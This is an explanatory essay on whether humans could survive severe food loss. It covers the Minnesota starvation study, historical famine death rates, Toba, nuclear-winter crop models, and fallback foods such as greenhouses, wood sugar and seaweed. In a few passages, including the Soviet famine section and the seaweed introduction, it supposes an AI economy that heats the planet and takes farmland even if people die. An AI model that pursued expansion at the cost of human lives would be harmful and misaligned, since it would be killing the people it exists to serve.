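The most careful study of partial starvation began in 1944, when the physiologist Ansel Keys recruited 36 young men at the University of Minnesota to learn how to feed the starving people of wartime Europe. *Modeling transitions in body composition* describes the design and uses data from 32 of them, all conscientious objectors aged 20 to 33. For 12 weeks the men ate normally, about 3,490 kilocalories a day by the end, and walked 22 miles a week outdoors. They then spent 24 weeks on reduced rations and 20 weeks recovering. *One Page in the History of Starvation and Refeeding* gives the reduced diet as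 1,600 to 1,800 kilocalories a day, about half their earlier intake. None of the men died or lost more than a quarter of his weight. A lighter body burns less energy, so weight loss slows, and a person's weight may eventually stabilize on a diet that was at first far too small. This adaptation can't make up for an extremely small diet, and some prisoners in Nazi camps starved on 400 to 800 kilocalories a day or less.

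The Minnesota volunteers had clean water, medical care and no epidemics. In famines, infection often kills people before they run out of fat and muscle. Hunger weakens the immune system and the lining of the gut. Hungry people also drink dirty water and crowd into towns and relief camps, where typhus, dysentery and measles spread. A small community with clean water and few visitors would avoid some of these infections, even on the same rations.

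A diet with enough calories can still be deadly if it lacks essential nutrients. An adult needs roughly 0.8 grams of protein per kilogram of body weight a day, or 56 grams for a 70-kilogram person. The body's store of thiamine (vitamin B1) lasts only a few weeks, and running out can cause Wernicke–Korsakoff syndrome, a form of brain damage that doctors have seen in hunger strikers. Scurvy appears after one to three months without vitamin C, but about 10 milligrams a day, the amount in a small helping of fresh greens, prevents it. Stores of vitamin B12 usually last for years, so a diet without it can seem safe for a long time.

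Fat reserves can carry people through a gap of a few months between food supplies, but not through a shortage that lasts for years. Children have the smallest reserves.

The volunteers in all these experiments were healthy adults, but a community must also raise children to last. Severe hunger stops many women from ovulating. Foster and colleagues describe a study of 91 pregnant farmers who worked in the heat in the Gambia. Only 53 per cent of the pregnancies ended normally. About a quarter of the babies were small for their age, 13 per cent came early and 3 per cent were stillborn. The study had no comparison group in a cooler place, so poverty and disease may account for some of this. But the harm seemed to increase with the strain on the mother's body, and her core temperature predicted it poorly, so a climate could reduce births well before it was hot enough to kill adults.

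## What share of people died in past famines and climate shocks?

None of the Minnesota volunteers died on half rations, but real famines have sometimes killed a quarter or even a third of a population. Most killed a much smaller share. People who argue that humans would adapt can cite this as evidence that killing everyone is hard. The strength of that evidence depends on how accurate the figures are and whether a failed harvest is comparable to an AI economy that altered the whole planet.

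### How historians count the dead

The mortality fraction of an event is the share of the population that dies because of it, beyond the deaths expected without it. Iceland in the 1780s is a useful example because its pastors recorded burials and baptisms. The Laki volcanic fissure began erupting in June 1783 and continued for eight months. Acid haze damaged the grass and ash containing fluorine poisoned the livestock, in a country that got half its calories from dairy. *More poison than words can describe* (Wieners and Hálfdanarson, 2023) reports 11,078 deaths in 1784 and 1785, compared with about 3,040 expected in two normal years. The excess was roughly 8,030 deaths, or 16 per cent of the 49,753 people alive at the start of 1784.

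The population fell by 19 per cent over the same two years, because births fell as well. There were 1,706 births, about 1,300 fewer than usual. Estimating deaths only from headcounts before and after would count those missing births as deaths. Migration causes a similar error within a country, since refugees from the farming districts often died on the coast and raised the death rates there.

Few old famines left such good records. Nobody registered deaths in Ireland in the 1840s, so historians estimate how large the population would have been without the famine and subtract the number who were left, as Ó Gráda explains in *Making Famine History* (2007). The Harvard Ukrainian Research Institute's *Total Direct Famine Losses in Ukraine by Region, 1932-1934* describes how demographers reconstructed Soviet Ukraine's population year by year from three censuses, one of which the government had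 falsified. Medieval England had no census, so historians work from village court records, such as payments owed by nearly all males over twelve. Schofield (2016), in *The market, economic growth and famine in the medieval English countryside*, calls their estimates "far from robust".

Death tolls reported during a famine can be too low or too high. In 1943 the British minister responsible for India put deaths in Bengal at about 1,000 a week, when the true figure was about 40,000. In the 1990s many people believed that famine had killed three million North Koreans, but Ó Gráda thinks the number was well under one million.

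The share who died also depends on which population is counted. By Ó Gráda's figures, the Soviet famine of 1932–33 killed about 4 per cent of the Soviet population. A demographer quoted in the Kyiv Post puts the losses for 1932–34 at 3.2 per cent in Russia, 13.3 per cent in Ukraine and 22.4 per cent in Kazakhstan. Within Ukraine, about 16 per cent of the rural population died, compared with 4 per cent of the urban population.

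### The worst famines and the coldest years

Rain and floods ruined harvests across northern Europe from 1315 to 1317. Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Great Famine* says that towns and the countryside each lost 5 to 10 per cent of their people. Schofield reports an estimate of 10 per cent for England. Slavin's *Market Failure during the Great Famine in England and Wales (1315-7)* gives 10 to 15 per cent for northern Europe. In a later book, which the blog Philobiblon quotes in *Notes from Experiencing Famine in Fourteenth-Century Britain*, Slavin says that England most likely lost 15 to 20 per cent.

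Slavin raised his estimate of the deaths but lowered his estimate of the harvest losses. His earlier paper has English crop yields 40 per cent below normal in 1315 and 60 per cent below in 1316, whereas the book gives 25 per cent for each year. He blames war, hoarding and poorly functioning markets for much of the toll. Schofield is less sure that the markets failed, and argues that English trade continued through the worst years.

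Finland probably suffered Europe's deadliest famine as a share of population. Alfani and Ó Gráda (2018), in *Famine and Disease in Economic History*, write that hunger may have killed one Finn in four in 1696–97, and one person in five in what are now Estonia and Latvia. A review in Books from Finland of Mirkka Lappalainen's history, *Jumalan vihan ruoska. Suuri nälänhätä Suomessa 1695–1697* (2012), puts the Finnish loss at nearly a third. The Chinese famine of 1959–61 probably killed more people than any other in history, but estimates range from 15 to 43 million deaths, or between 2 and 7 per cent of the population.

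Volcanic cooling is the closest historical parallel to a sunlight-loss scenario, and its death tolls are the hardest to pin down. Eruptions in 536 and 540 reduced the energy reaching the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. Toohey, Krüger and colleagues (2016) calculate that the reduction over a decade was larger than any in reconstructions of the past 1,200 years. The archaeologist Bo Gräslund has estimated that Sweden's population halved during the sixth century, as Science Norway reports in *The long, harsh Fimbul winter is not a myth*. Another Science Norway article describes a Norwegian farm that its owners probably abandoned in that century and nobody resettled until the late tenth.

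However, a halving over a century doesn't measure the share of people that two eruptions killed. Bubonic plague may have reached Scandinavia in the same years, and farming had already strained the land. Gjerpe, in *The 536 Dust Veil Event and the Long 6th Century*, complains that people have used the dust cloud to explain, at least in part, every change in Scandinavia in that century.

The 1815 eruption of the Indonesian volcano Tambora killed 10,000 or 11,000 people directly. Famine and disease killed another 49,000 to 90,000 on Sumbawa and two neighbouring islands, according to *1815 eruption of Mount Tambora*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. Europe had almost no summer in 1816, and food riots broke out. A typhus outbreak in Ireland at the time killed over 40,000 people, according to Smith College. That was less than 1 per cent of the Irish population. Alfani and Ó Gráda consider the European crisis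 of 1816 small compared with the famines of the 1690s.

| Event | Share of people who died | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, sixth century | Possibly half, over many decades; causes disputed | Science Norway; Gjerpe |
| England and northern Europe, 1315–17 | 5–20% | Macmillan; Schofield; Slavin; Philobiblon |
| Finland, 1695–97 | 25–33% | Alfani and Ó Gráda; Books from Finland |
| Ireland, 1740–41 | 13%, a rough guess | Ó Gráda |
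| Iceland, 1784–85 | 16% | Wieners and Hálfdanarson |
| Ireland, after Tambora | Under 1% | Smith College |
| Ireland, 1846–52 | 12% | Ó Gráda |
| Finland, 1868 | 7% | Ó Gráda |
| Ukraine, 1932–34 | 13% | Harvard Ukrainian Research Institute |
| Leningrad under siege, 1941–44 | About 33% | Ó Gráda |
| China, 1959–61 | 2–7% | Ó Gráda |

### Why most people survived

The size of a food shortage tends to limit how many people die from it. If a harvest supplies 70 per cent of what a population needs and everyone shares equally, most healthy adults can live on that for months. If the rich eat their fill and the poor get nothing, about 30 per cent of people may starve, but there is enough food for the rest. Deaths go well beyond the shortfall only if something besides hunger kills people, or if the survivors cannot plant the next crop. This limit gives no protection once the harvest falls close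 to zero, because the shortfall then covers nearly everyone.

Ó Gráda finds that most famines also lasted no more than a year or two. Even poor farming societies can often get through one bad harvest, and the worst famines usually followed two or more in a row. Such runs were rare. In Indian records from the early 1890s to 1947, wheat and rice harvests each fell more than 20 per cent below trend twice running in about 2 per cent of years. During the famine of 1315–17, English estates set aside a large part of their grain as seed. According to Slavin, this left people with less to eat but meant there would be another crop.

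In past famines, people could often leave or bring in food from elsewhere. About a million people emigrated from Ireland during the famine of the 1840s, and more would have died if they had stayed to compete for food. In England, hungry people moved to the towns. Relief could also work well when a government wanted it to. In the summer of 1847, Irish soup kitchens fed more than a third of the population, and historians think they saved more lives than the workhouses.

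Icelanders had less help, because Danish food aid did not arrive until July 1784, more than a year after the eruption began, and then only in small amounts. The haze had also damaged the berries, lyme grass and edible moss that they normally ate when food was short. Sea fish were unharmed, and families left the ruined farms for the fishing coasts. In the north-east, sea ice kept the boats in, and about 24 times as many people as usual died in the spring of 1784. Unfamiliar or spoiled food also poisons some famine victims.

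Most people in these societies grew or caught much of their own food, so a closed port or a distant war did not immediately leave them with nothing to eat. But relying on their own crops made them vulnerable when those crops failed. Ó Gráda finds that within a country, famine is usually worst in remote, crowded regions that rely on few products. Ireland's dependence on the potato is the extreme case. Self-sufficiency therefore protects villages better against a collapse of trade than against a change in the local climate.

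The people who could rebuild a population were also more likely to survive famines. Young children and the old made up most of the dead, and women survived better than men, probably because they carry more fat. Births often rebounded afterwards. More children were born in China in 1962 than in any year since 1951, and England's population seems to have recovered within about thirty years of the Great Famine, just before the Black Death. Ireland's population did not recover like this. Two-fifths of births in besieged Leningrad were premature in the first half of 1942, so a famine lasting decades might end a community through lost births even if many adults survived.

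### What made famines deadlier

In most famines, infectious disease killed more people than outright starvation did. In Connacht, one of the worst-hit parts of Ireland, starvation accounted for about 5 per cent of the excess deaths in 1846–50, dysentery and diarrhoea for 16 per cent and fever for 24 per cent. Disease can also kill a larger share of a population than hunger does. Alfani and Ó Gráda estimate that the first wave of the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe and the Mediterranean. Their overview, *Famines in Europe*, cites an estimate of up to three-fifths.

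Leningrad was an exception. The city's authorities controlled epidemics so well that fewer people died of typhus, typhoid and dysentery in December 1941 than a year earlier, before the siege. About a third of the population died anyway, because an army kept food out. Good sanitation and an organised government can do little for people who have no food supply and cannot leave.

Governments have often turned a shortage into a famine. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025) concludes that drought and similar climate problems rarely cause famine without war or harmful policy. *The timing and causes of famines in Europe* (Alfani and Ó Gráda, 2018) attributes most European famines before about 1710 to bad weather and too many people for the available land, and finds that war and political decisions mattered more afterwards. In Ireland, the British government withdrew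 most of its aid while people were still dying. The economist Amartya Sen argued that hoarding and panic buying made a moderate rice shortage in Bengal in 1943 much worse, although historians still disagree about how much food there was.

The Soviet famine of the early 1930s is the nearest precedent for an industrial expansion that sacrifices people's lives. Stalin's government took grain from the countryside and exported 1.6 million tonnes of it in 1932–33 to help pay for rapid industrialisation. Some historians call the famine a deliberate mass murder of Ukrainians, while others find no evidence of intent and blame a regime that put industrialisation ahead of lives. Even if the deaths were unintended, Soviet planners needed living peasants to grow the next year's grain. A self-sufficient AI economy would not need farmers, so it could keep taking land even if they all died.

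### Did the Toba eruption nearly wipe out humanity?

About 74,000 years ago Toba, a volcano on Sumatra, erupted dozens of times as much magma as Tambora did in 1815. In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose proposed that the resulting volcanic winter reduced humanity to perhaps ten thousand people or fewer. If he was right, a disruption lasting a few years nearly drove humans extinct.

The proposal seemed to explain why living people are genetically so alike. Human genetic diversity is roughly what an idealised population would have if it had stayed at about 10,000 breeding adults for a very long time. Geneticists call this number the effective population size. It can be far below the real headcount, for example when some families leave many descendants and others leave none. The small groups that left Africa would also have taken only part of the continent's diversity with them, even without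 a disaster.

Most archaeological evidence counts against Ambrose. At Jwalapuram in southern India, excavators found similar stone tools below and above the Toba ash, although they cannot be certain which human species made them. At Pinnacle Point on the South African coast, microscopic glass from the eruption marks its date, and people kept living there afterwards. In 2024, researchers working at Shinfa-Metema 1 in north-western Ethiopia reported that its inhabitants ate more fish after the eruption, when drier weather had shrunk the river. Sediment from Lake Malawi shows no marked cooling in East Africa at the time.

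A thin layer of soil at these sites may represent many years, so a group could have lost most of its members in a terrible decade and recovered without the loss being visible. But if humanity had nearly died out, people should have vanished from most regions for a long time, and these sites show no such gap. The effects of the eruption probably varied widely by region, which left some people in places where they could still find food.

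### How far does the record apply to the whole planet?

The fractions in the table are shares of the population of a country or city, and the same deaths are a tiny share of humanity. In the late 1870s, famines in India and China killed some 16 to 20 million people, about 1.5 per cent of a world population of 1.3 billion. Even then, most of the world was outside the disaster area and could trade, take in migrants or send help. A disruption of the whole planet would leave no unaffected region to do this.

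The climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a 150 Tg nuclear winter could kill more than five billion people within about two years if international trade stopped and farming did not adapt. That is about four-fifths of the world population they assumed, and well over twice the share that died in Finland in the 1690s. The medieval famine followed the loss of perhaps a quarter to a half of the grain for two years, while in models of the worst nuclear winters the harvest falls by about 90 per cent.

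More than a billion people would still be alive in that model after the second year, so even this estimate falls well short of extinction. Famine in a nuclear winter is still self-limiting, because each death leaves more food for others and the sky eventually clears. If machines were warming the planet, however, human deaths would not cool it. The record of famines therefore supports the claim that some people would survive a severe loss of food, but it provides little evidence about whether they could survive a climate that kept getting hotter.

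The evidence also has a survivorship bias, since only people whose ancestors survived can study it. If an eruption like Toba's had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, any survivors would still find that humanity had survived every eruption so far, just as they would if eruptions were harmless. Our existence is therefore only weak evidence that such events are safe, although philosophers disagree about how large a correction to make. The condition of the survivors is more informative. If Toba had come close to killing everyone, archaeologists should find traces of a few scattered groups, but the African sites look nothing like that.

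This bias hardly affects the famines in the table. Historians in other countries could still write about Finland if every Finn had died in 1697. They also know of communities that disappeared, including the Norse settlements in Greenland, which were empty by about 1500 after several centuries of farming. Colder weather, declining trade and emigration may all have contributed. The Inuit, who hunted seals and whales instead of keeping cattle, continued to live in Greenland.

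## Can relocated crops, greenhouses, wood sugar and fungi replace lost harvests?

The Inuit food supply did not depend on hay or grain. ALLFED and other researchers want the whole world to have a similar backup. Their usual test case is a nuclear winter in which war sends 150 million tonnes (150 Tg) of soot into the stratosphere.

### How much food would a nuclear winter destroy?

Lili Xia's estimate of more than five billion deaths comes from a chain of models, described in Rutgers' *Even a nuclear conflict between new nuclear states would decimate crop production*. Her team calculated the soot from six possible wars, five between India and Pakistan and one between the United States and Russia. A climate model simulated how the soot would spread around the world and change the weather. A crop model then estimated each country's yields of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and the team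 also examined pasture and sea fish. The smallest war, with about 5 million tonnes of soot, would cut the world's calorie production by 7 per cent within five years, a bigger fall than any since global records began in 1961. The largest would cut it by about 90 per cent three to four years after the fighting.

The 150 Tg figure assumes 4,400 explosions of 100 kilotons each over cities, followed by fires. By the end of the second year, the world's croplands would be on average 16 °C colder, with 68 per cent less rain and 85 per cent less sunlight, according to Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*. Fishing could not fill the gap because, by their figures, sea fish now provide less than 1 per cent as many calories as crops do, and the catch would shrink too.

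A Pennsylvania State University-led team that included Xia has since modelled maize with different software and reached similar results. Shi, Montes and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, found that production would fall by 7 per cent after the smallest war and by 80 per cent after the largest, and would take 7 to 12 years to recover. Stronger ultraviolet light could take away another 7 per cent, because hot soot and nitrogen oxides from the fireballs destroy ozone. Mulhollem, in *Simulating the unthinkable*, the university's account of the work, adds the two losses to get a worst case of 87 per cent. That may be slightly too high, because the ultraviolet damage peaks six to eight years after the war, when the worst of the cold has probably passed.

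Both results depend on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere, and scientists disagree about that. *Extinction of the human species*, a review, notes that Reisner and colleagues expect burning cities to produce less soot and spread it less widely, which would make the cooling milder. The 150 Tg winter is best treated as a severe test of the food system, and a real nuclear war might be easier to survive.

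### Moving crops towards the equator

In a 150 Tg winter, the ground in much of Russia and North America would freeze, and most of the remaining harvest would come from the tropics. Tropical land would cool by about 12.5 °C, so a lowland that now averages 27 °C would average 14 or 15 °C, which is poor weather for rice but tolerable for potatoes. Farmers there would therefore have to switch to cool-climate crops.

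Rivers and colleagues used a crop simulation to choose what to plant. Sugar beet and potatoes produced the most calories per hectare, rapeseed the most fat and wheat the most protein. In their plan, potatoes expand from 1.7 to 14 per cent of the world's food cropland and rapeseed from 2.5 to 7 per cent. Farmers also plant slightly more wheat and sugar beet, and halve the area of maize, rice, soybeans and several other crops.

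In the coldest year, these changes raise the harvest from 11 to 17 per cent of normal. That adds about 350 kilocalories per person per day, but five-sixths of the normal harvest is still lost. The researchers estimated the improvement by raising the fraction of the harvest that survives in each country to the power of 0.8, rather than by simulating each country. A country that would otherwise keep half its harvest would get 57 per cent, and a country that would lose everything would still have nothing.

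A shortage of seed could delay the switch. Farmers grow potatoes from other potatoes, and normally plant about two tonnes per hectare to harvest about twenty. Planting eight times the usual area would use most of a normal world harvest as seed, when people would most need it as food. Shi and colleagues found the same problem with maize. Switching to faster-maturing varieties as the temperature changed could increase production by 10 per cent over the recovery, but there may not be enough of the right seed. They propose storing kits of seed and instructions for each region before any disaster. Rivers and colleagues assume that new crops improve the harvest after ten months, but note that farmers would be growing unfamiliar crops and that the estimate leaves out ultraviolet damage.

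New Zealand would not have to move its crops very far, because the ocean would keep it relatively warm. Even a severe nuclear winter might cool it by only about 5 °C. In *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, Wilson, Payne and Boyd (2023) used linear programming, a method for finding the best mix of quantities under fixed limits, to find the smallest area of frost-resistant crops that could give all 5.1 million New Zealanders their present energy and protein. The best mix was 97 per cent wheat and 3 per cent carrots, grown on 116,000 hectares, or 19 per cent of the country's cropland. If a 150 Tg nuclear winter cut yields by 61 per cent, the same diet would need 48 per cent of cropland.

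To grow that much wheat, New Zealand would need more than six times the 43,500 hectares it had in 2021. The frost-resistant crops it grows now would cover only 29 per cent of the population's energy needs in a 150 Tg winter. Wilson and colleagues left out potatoes because frost of even a degree or two damages the leaves, so plans that rely on potatoes in cooled tropical highlands may also be at risk.

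New Zealand also has a lot of grass, and its pasture plants survive frost. García Martínez and colleagues list New Zealand, Australia and Uruguay as countries that might feed themselves through a 150 Tg winter even without diverting animal feed. New Zealand's food exports alone could supply its people with 3.9 times the energy they eat. But most of these exports are dairy products such as milk powder, which depend on imported diesel and fertiliser, daily collection by truck or train, and large factories. Wheat is easier to store and process, although New Zealand's wheat farmers also rely on imported fuel, fertiliser and pesticides.

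### Covering crops with plastic

A simple greenhouse is a frame covered with plastic film, which lets in sunlight and slows the escape of warm air. Rivers and colleagues estimate that in the tropics it would reduce the cooling from 12.5 to 9 °C. To estimate the effect on yields, they use growing degree days, a running total of how far each day's temperature exceeds the minimum at which a plant grows. If potatoes need more than 7.2 °C, a day that averages 14.2 °C contributes seven degree days, and a greenhouse that keeps the air 3.5 °C warmer raises that to 10.5. Assuming that yields rise in proportion to degree days, they calculate gains of 36 to 51 per cent for wheat and potatoes, and settle on 44 per cent.

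Their plan covers 190 million hectares, nearly the area of Mexico and 13.3 per cent of the world's cropland. A 44 per cent gain on that land would raise the total harvest by only about 6 per cent, unless builders put the greenhouses on the best land. The calculation also counts only the added warmth and leaves out the light that plastic film blocks, even though light is already scarce in a nuclear winter. Earlier work by Alvarado and colleagues suggested the world could build 250 million hectares of greenhouses in three years, but Rivers and colleagues think the cost might slow construction, because people would buy cheaper foods first.

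Greenhouses and cool-weather crops help farmers grow food in a colder climate. If an AI economy heated the planet instead, greenhouses would make fields even hotter, and farmers would have to move their crops towards the poles.

### Feeding people before animals and cars

Crops that now go to animals and fuel look like a large reserve of food. According to García Martínez and colleagues, the maize that the United States turned into ethanol in 2022 contained enough calories for about 600 million people, nearly twice its population. Biofuels supplied only about 5 per cent as much energy as the country's petroleum fuels, so losing them would have little effect on drivers. Argentina also grows enough calories for about 600 million people, 13 times its population, but only enough for 110 million is left after meat and biofuel production. In a 150 Tg winter, it could not feed its own people if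 those industries carried on as usual, but it could feed almost four times its population if it gave the crops to people instead.

Most countries have much less to divert, and that amount shrinks with the harvest. By the figures in Rivers and colleagues, the world's crops now contain about 5,500 kilocalories per person per day, including what goes to animals and fuel. If 11 per cent of the harvest survives, that falls to about 610 kilocalories, less than a third of the 2,100 people need, even if they eat all of it. This explains why Xia's team found that diverting feed and cutting waste helped little after the largest war, although they could prevent famine after a small one.

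Farmers could keep some animals, because cattle can live on grass and straw. A kilogram of this feed yields about 400 kilocalories as milk but only 22 as beef. Rivers and colleagues therefore assume that farmers would keep dairy herds and stop breeding other animals that eat human food. Slaughterhouses could work only about 10 per cent faster than usual, so reducing livestock numbers would take time.

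High grain prices would push farmers and fuel companies to supply more food, but perhaps too slowly. In the United States and many other countries, biofuel laws require a fixed volume of fuel even when harvests are bad. García Martínez and colleagues suggest changing these laws so that the requirement lapses when food prices become very high. Crops normally used for fuel would then act as a food reserve that governments don't have to store.

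### Sugar and mushrooms from wood

Wood contains a lot of energy, but people lack the enzymes to digest its main ingredient, cellulose, which is a long chain of glucose molecules. A factory can remove the lignin that binds wood together, then use acid or enzymes to split the cellulose and the related hemicellulose into the sugars glucose and xylose. Paper mills already separate cellulose from lignin, and breweries have suitable tanks, so Throup and colleagues proposed in 2021 that both could be converted quickly to make sugar.

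How much food wood sugar could provide depends on how many suitable factories a country has. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, asks whether the United States could survive if all its crops died at once. Its ethanol plants, breweries and paper mills could produce enough wood sugar in a year for about 52 per cent of the population's calories, using about 40 per cent of the annual wood harvest. Dead trees could be used too, because wood rots slowly. Since some factories may be impossible to convert, Richards counts on a year's production providing only about three months' worth of food.

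The United States has unusually large paper and ethanol industries. Rivers and colleagues assume that the world converts two-thirds of its paper mills. In their model without food trade, no single new food, including wood sugar, feeds more than an extra 6 per cent of the world's population. But wood sugar would still be useful where the ground is frozen and little will grow, because many cold countries have both forests and paper mills. Sugar provides energy but no protein, fat or vitamins, so people would also need other foods.

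Mushrooms are more nutritious than sugar and can grow on logs or sawdust without a factory, but they would be a very wasteful way to feed a country. Richards estimates that they need 15 to 25 times as much wood per calorie as wood sugar, because a fungus burns much of its food to stay alive and puts much of the rest into the threads that run through the wood. On Richards's figures, providing all of the country's calories as sugar would take about 77 per cent of the annual wood harvest, so providing them as mushrooms would take roughly 12 to 19 times the annual harvest. People also could not eat enough mushrooms. Fresh oyster mushrooms are mostly water, and getting 2,100 kilocalories from them would mean eating more than six kilograms a day.

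Fungi could be more useful for turning wood sugar into protein. The meat substitute Quorn is made from a fungus that grows in tanks on glucose, which could come from wood. The process needs sterile equipment and a source of nitrogen, so it depends on industry, much like the single-cell protein that bacteria can make from natural gas.

### What the responses add up to

Rivers and colleagues combined most of these responses, though not mushrooms, in one model. It covers the first ten years of a 150 Tg winter, month by month. In each month, people can eat stored food, crops, meat, milk, fish and whichever new foods are ready. The model calculates the schedule of eating and storing food that maximises the ratio of calories eaten to calories needed in the worst month. It does this for each country separately if food trade stops, and once for the whole world if trade continues.

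Rivers and colleagues estimate that, with no trade and no adaptation, 15 per cent of people could get 2,100 kilocalories a day if everyone else got nothing. Xia's team got 19 per cent under similar assumptions, but this is weak confirmation, because Rivers's team took its crop-loss figures from Xia's work.

| Measures in place | Share fed without food trade | Share fed with food trade |
|---|---|---|
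| Less waste; biofuel stops after 6 months and edible animal feed after 12 | 29% | 52% |
| Also rationing of stored food, and people eat before animals | 51% | 69% |
| Also relocated crops, greenhouses, wood sugar, seaweed and single-cell protein | 68% | 109% |

The 109 per cent figure is the main reason for optimism about a nuclear winter. It comes to about 2,290 kilocalories per person per day, so the surplus is small. The figure would fall by 41 percentage points if trade stopped and by 40 if the new foods failed.

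Trade is the more doubtful of the two. Governments restricted food exports when rice prices rose in 2007 and 2008, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, though these shocks were tiny by comparison. Rivers and colleagues think that most food trade would stop unless countries had agreed beforehand to keep it going. Without food trade, even a normal harvest, carefully rationed, would feed only 94 per cent of the world's people. Countries that rely on imports could run short of food even if exporters wanted to help. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) used a network model of the food trade in which many countries lost between 50 and 100 per cent of their imports after a loss of sunlight.

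Rationing has to begin while food is still plentiful. The model starts with enough stored food to give everyone 2,100 kilocalories a day for a year, before subtracting waste, which is twice the usual estimate of six months. Without rationing, people use up their stocks in the first year, before the harvest reaches its lowest point. The new foods then raise the share of people fed without trade by 11 percentage points instead of 17, because they cannot make up for the empty stores. In Nigeria, which has small stocks and harvests late in the year, food would run short within six months, and much of the new food would arrive too late.

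If people shared the food equally instead, more of them might live, at least for a while. The food needed to fully feed 69 per cent of the population would give everyone about 1,450 kilocalories a day. That is less than the Minnesota volunteers received during 24 weeks of semi-starvation, and the shortage would last for years.

Four of the five new foods need working factories. Paper mills make the sugar and fermentation plants make the protein, while greenhouses need plastic film and seaweed farms need rope. Relocated crops need less industry, but the estimate for them assumes that fertiliser factories keep producing at today's rate. Rivers and colleagues leave out damage to power grids and transport, financial collapse, and the loss of trade in fertiliser, seeds and pesticides. They also assume that governments and companies spent $30 million to $300 million on research and pilot plants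 before the war, and that construction begins within a month or two of it.

Rivers and colleagues assume that prices triple, and therefore expect food waste to fall from 24–29 per cent of production to 6–10 per cent. But many poor people could not buy food at those prices, so the researchers treat their percentages as upper limits on how many people would survive the famine.

The low figures matter more for the question of extinction. Even at the lowest, 15 per cent, more than a billion people would have enough to eat, which is similar to Xia's estimate. War, disorder and the loss of industry could greatly reduce that number. But countries such as Australia and Argentina would still have food to spare in this model, so hunger would be very unlikely to kill everyone.

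### Would people stay healthy on these foods?

The model counts only calories. In *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, Pham, García Martínez and colleagues (2022) checked whether the same kinds of food could also supply enough protein, fat, vitamins and minerals. They divided the response into three periods of three to nine months each, though the last could run longer. People would first live on stored crops and the meat of animals that farmers could no longer feed, then mainly on potatoes with some seaweed or wood sugar, and finally on relocated and greenhouse crops with single-cell protein. For each period, the researchers designed one diet with every expected food and another with an important food missing.

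Most of the diets came close to official recommendations, with gaps in vitamins D, E and K and sometimes in calcium. The worst was a first-period diet without stored grain or beans. It contained so much meat and fish that protein intake could become dangerous, but too little fibre and too few essential fatty acids. Replacing seaweed with wood sugar in the second period maintained calories but reduced minerals. If greenhouses failed in the third period, people would be very short of vitamin K and linoleic acid, a fat that vegetable oils normally supply.

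Pham and colleagues conclude that people can avoid life-threatening deficiencies if governments prepare and respond well. Many people today are short of vitamins D and E, which suggests that a population can survive a mild shortage of them. Small amounts of the right food or supplement could make up some of the shortfall. For example, mushrooms produce vitamin D under ultraviolet light, so they may be worth growing even though they supply few calories.

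These diets also depend on trade and working industry. They are designed for an average person weighing 62 kilograms who eats 2,100 kilocalories a day, which is too little for most adult men. The researchers leave the needs of infants, children and pregnant or breastfeeding women to future work, so it is still unclear whether a community could raise healthy children on these foods for ten years.

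## Could seaweed feed people, and what kind of ocean does it need?

Seaweed, one of the new foods in Rivers and colleagues' plan for a nuclear winter, needs no soil or complicated machinery. García Martínez and colleagues note that Koreans were already farming it on bamboo frames in the 1600s. Farmers today need suitable seawater and little equipment beyond ropes, anchors, floats and small boats. A nuclear winter would leave plenty of suitable water in the tropics, but an industrial expansion could heat that water, poison it or fill it with machinery.

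### How farmers grow seaweed

Seaweed has no true roots and absorbs nutrients through its whole surface, so a farmer only has to hold it near the light. Farmers raise many tropical species, including the red seaweeds of the genus Gracilaria, by tying cuttings to a rope and leaving them to grow. On one Philippine coast, the ropes hang one or two metres below the surface in water about five metres deep, according to the Marine Science Institute of the University of the Philippines. At harvest, farmers keep some of the crop as seed for the next one.

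*Seaweed cultivation* (Hinge, Grilo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a hectare starts with 12 tonnes of wet seaweed and is harvested at 36 tonnes. At a growth rate of 5 per cent a day, it allows 96 days for this, rather than the 23 that constant growth would take, because the plants shade one another as they thicken. Where the growth rate is 15 per cent, it allows 29 days. A hectare then yields 10 dry tonnes a year at the slower rate and 33 at the faster one. Before losses, that would supply enough calories for 29 people at the slower rate and 96 at the faster one, compared with about 18 for a hectare of wheat.

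Tending a hectare of seaweed by hand takes nearly 2,500 hours a year, more than a full-time job. Machines reduce this to 65 hours but raise the setup cost from about $4,000 a hectare to $124,000.

### The ocean in a nuclear winter

Jehn, Dingal and colleagues (2024), in *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War*, simulated how one species, *Gracilaria tikvahiae*, would grow across the world's oceans. According to ALLFED's *Seaweed Growth Model*, their software applies an existing growth model to ocean conditions from a climate simulation. Models of this kind usually multiply the maximum growth rate by a fraction for each of light, temperature, salinity and nutrients. If the maximum is 30 per cent a day and the fractions are 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 0.5, the seaweed grows by 10.8 per cent a day. If any fraction is close to zero, growth nearly stops, however good the other conditions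 are.

Temperature would be less of a problem at sea than on land because water cools slowly. In a 150 Tg nuclear winter, the sea surface would cool by about 6 °C on average, and Nautilus' *What Nuclear War Means for the Ocean* reports that it would take three to four years to reach its coldest. If the sea off Indonesia, now about 29 °C, cooled by the average amount, it would still be about 23 °C. Light would be scarce, but Pham and colleagues expect seaweed to grow with little sunlight and to escape the stronger ultraviolet radiation that could harm crops on land.

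The supply of nutrients at the surface would increase. In a warm sea, plankton near the surface use up the nitrate and phosphate, then die and sink, so nutrients build up in the cold water below. The warm surface water is lighter, which keeps the two layers apart. When the surface cools, its water becomes denser and sinks, and deeper water rises to replace it. *A new ocean state after nuclear war*, by Harrison, Rohr and colleagues (2022), finds that this mixing would become deeper, more widespread and longer lasting.

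The growth of plankton and other ocean plants would still fall by more than half because there would be too little light, according to Gruber's (2022) summary of that research. Deeper mixing makes this worse by carrying plankton down into the dark, whereas ropes hold seaweed near the surface. The loss of plankton also leaves more nutrients for the seaweed, as UP MSI points out. Jehn and colleagues therefore find that seaweed grows better after a more severe war.

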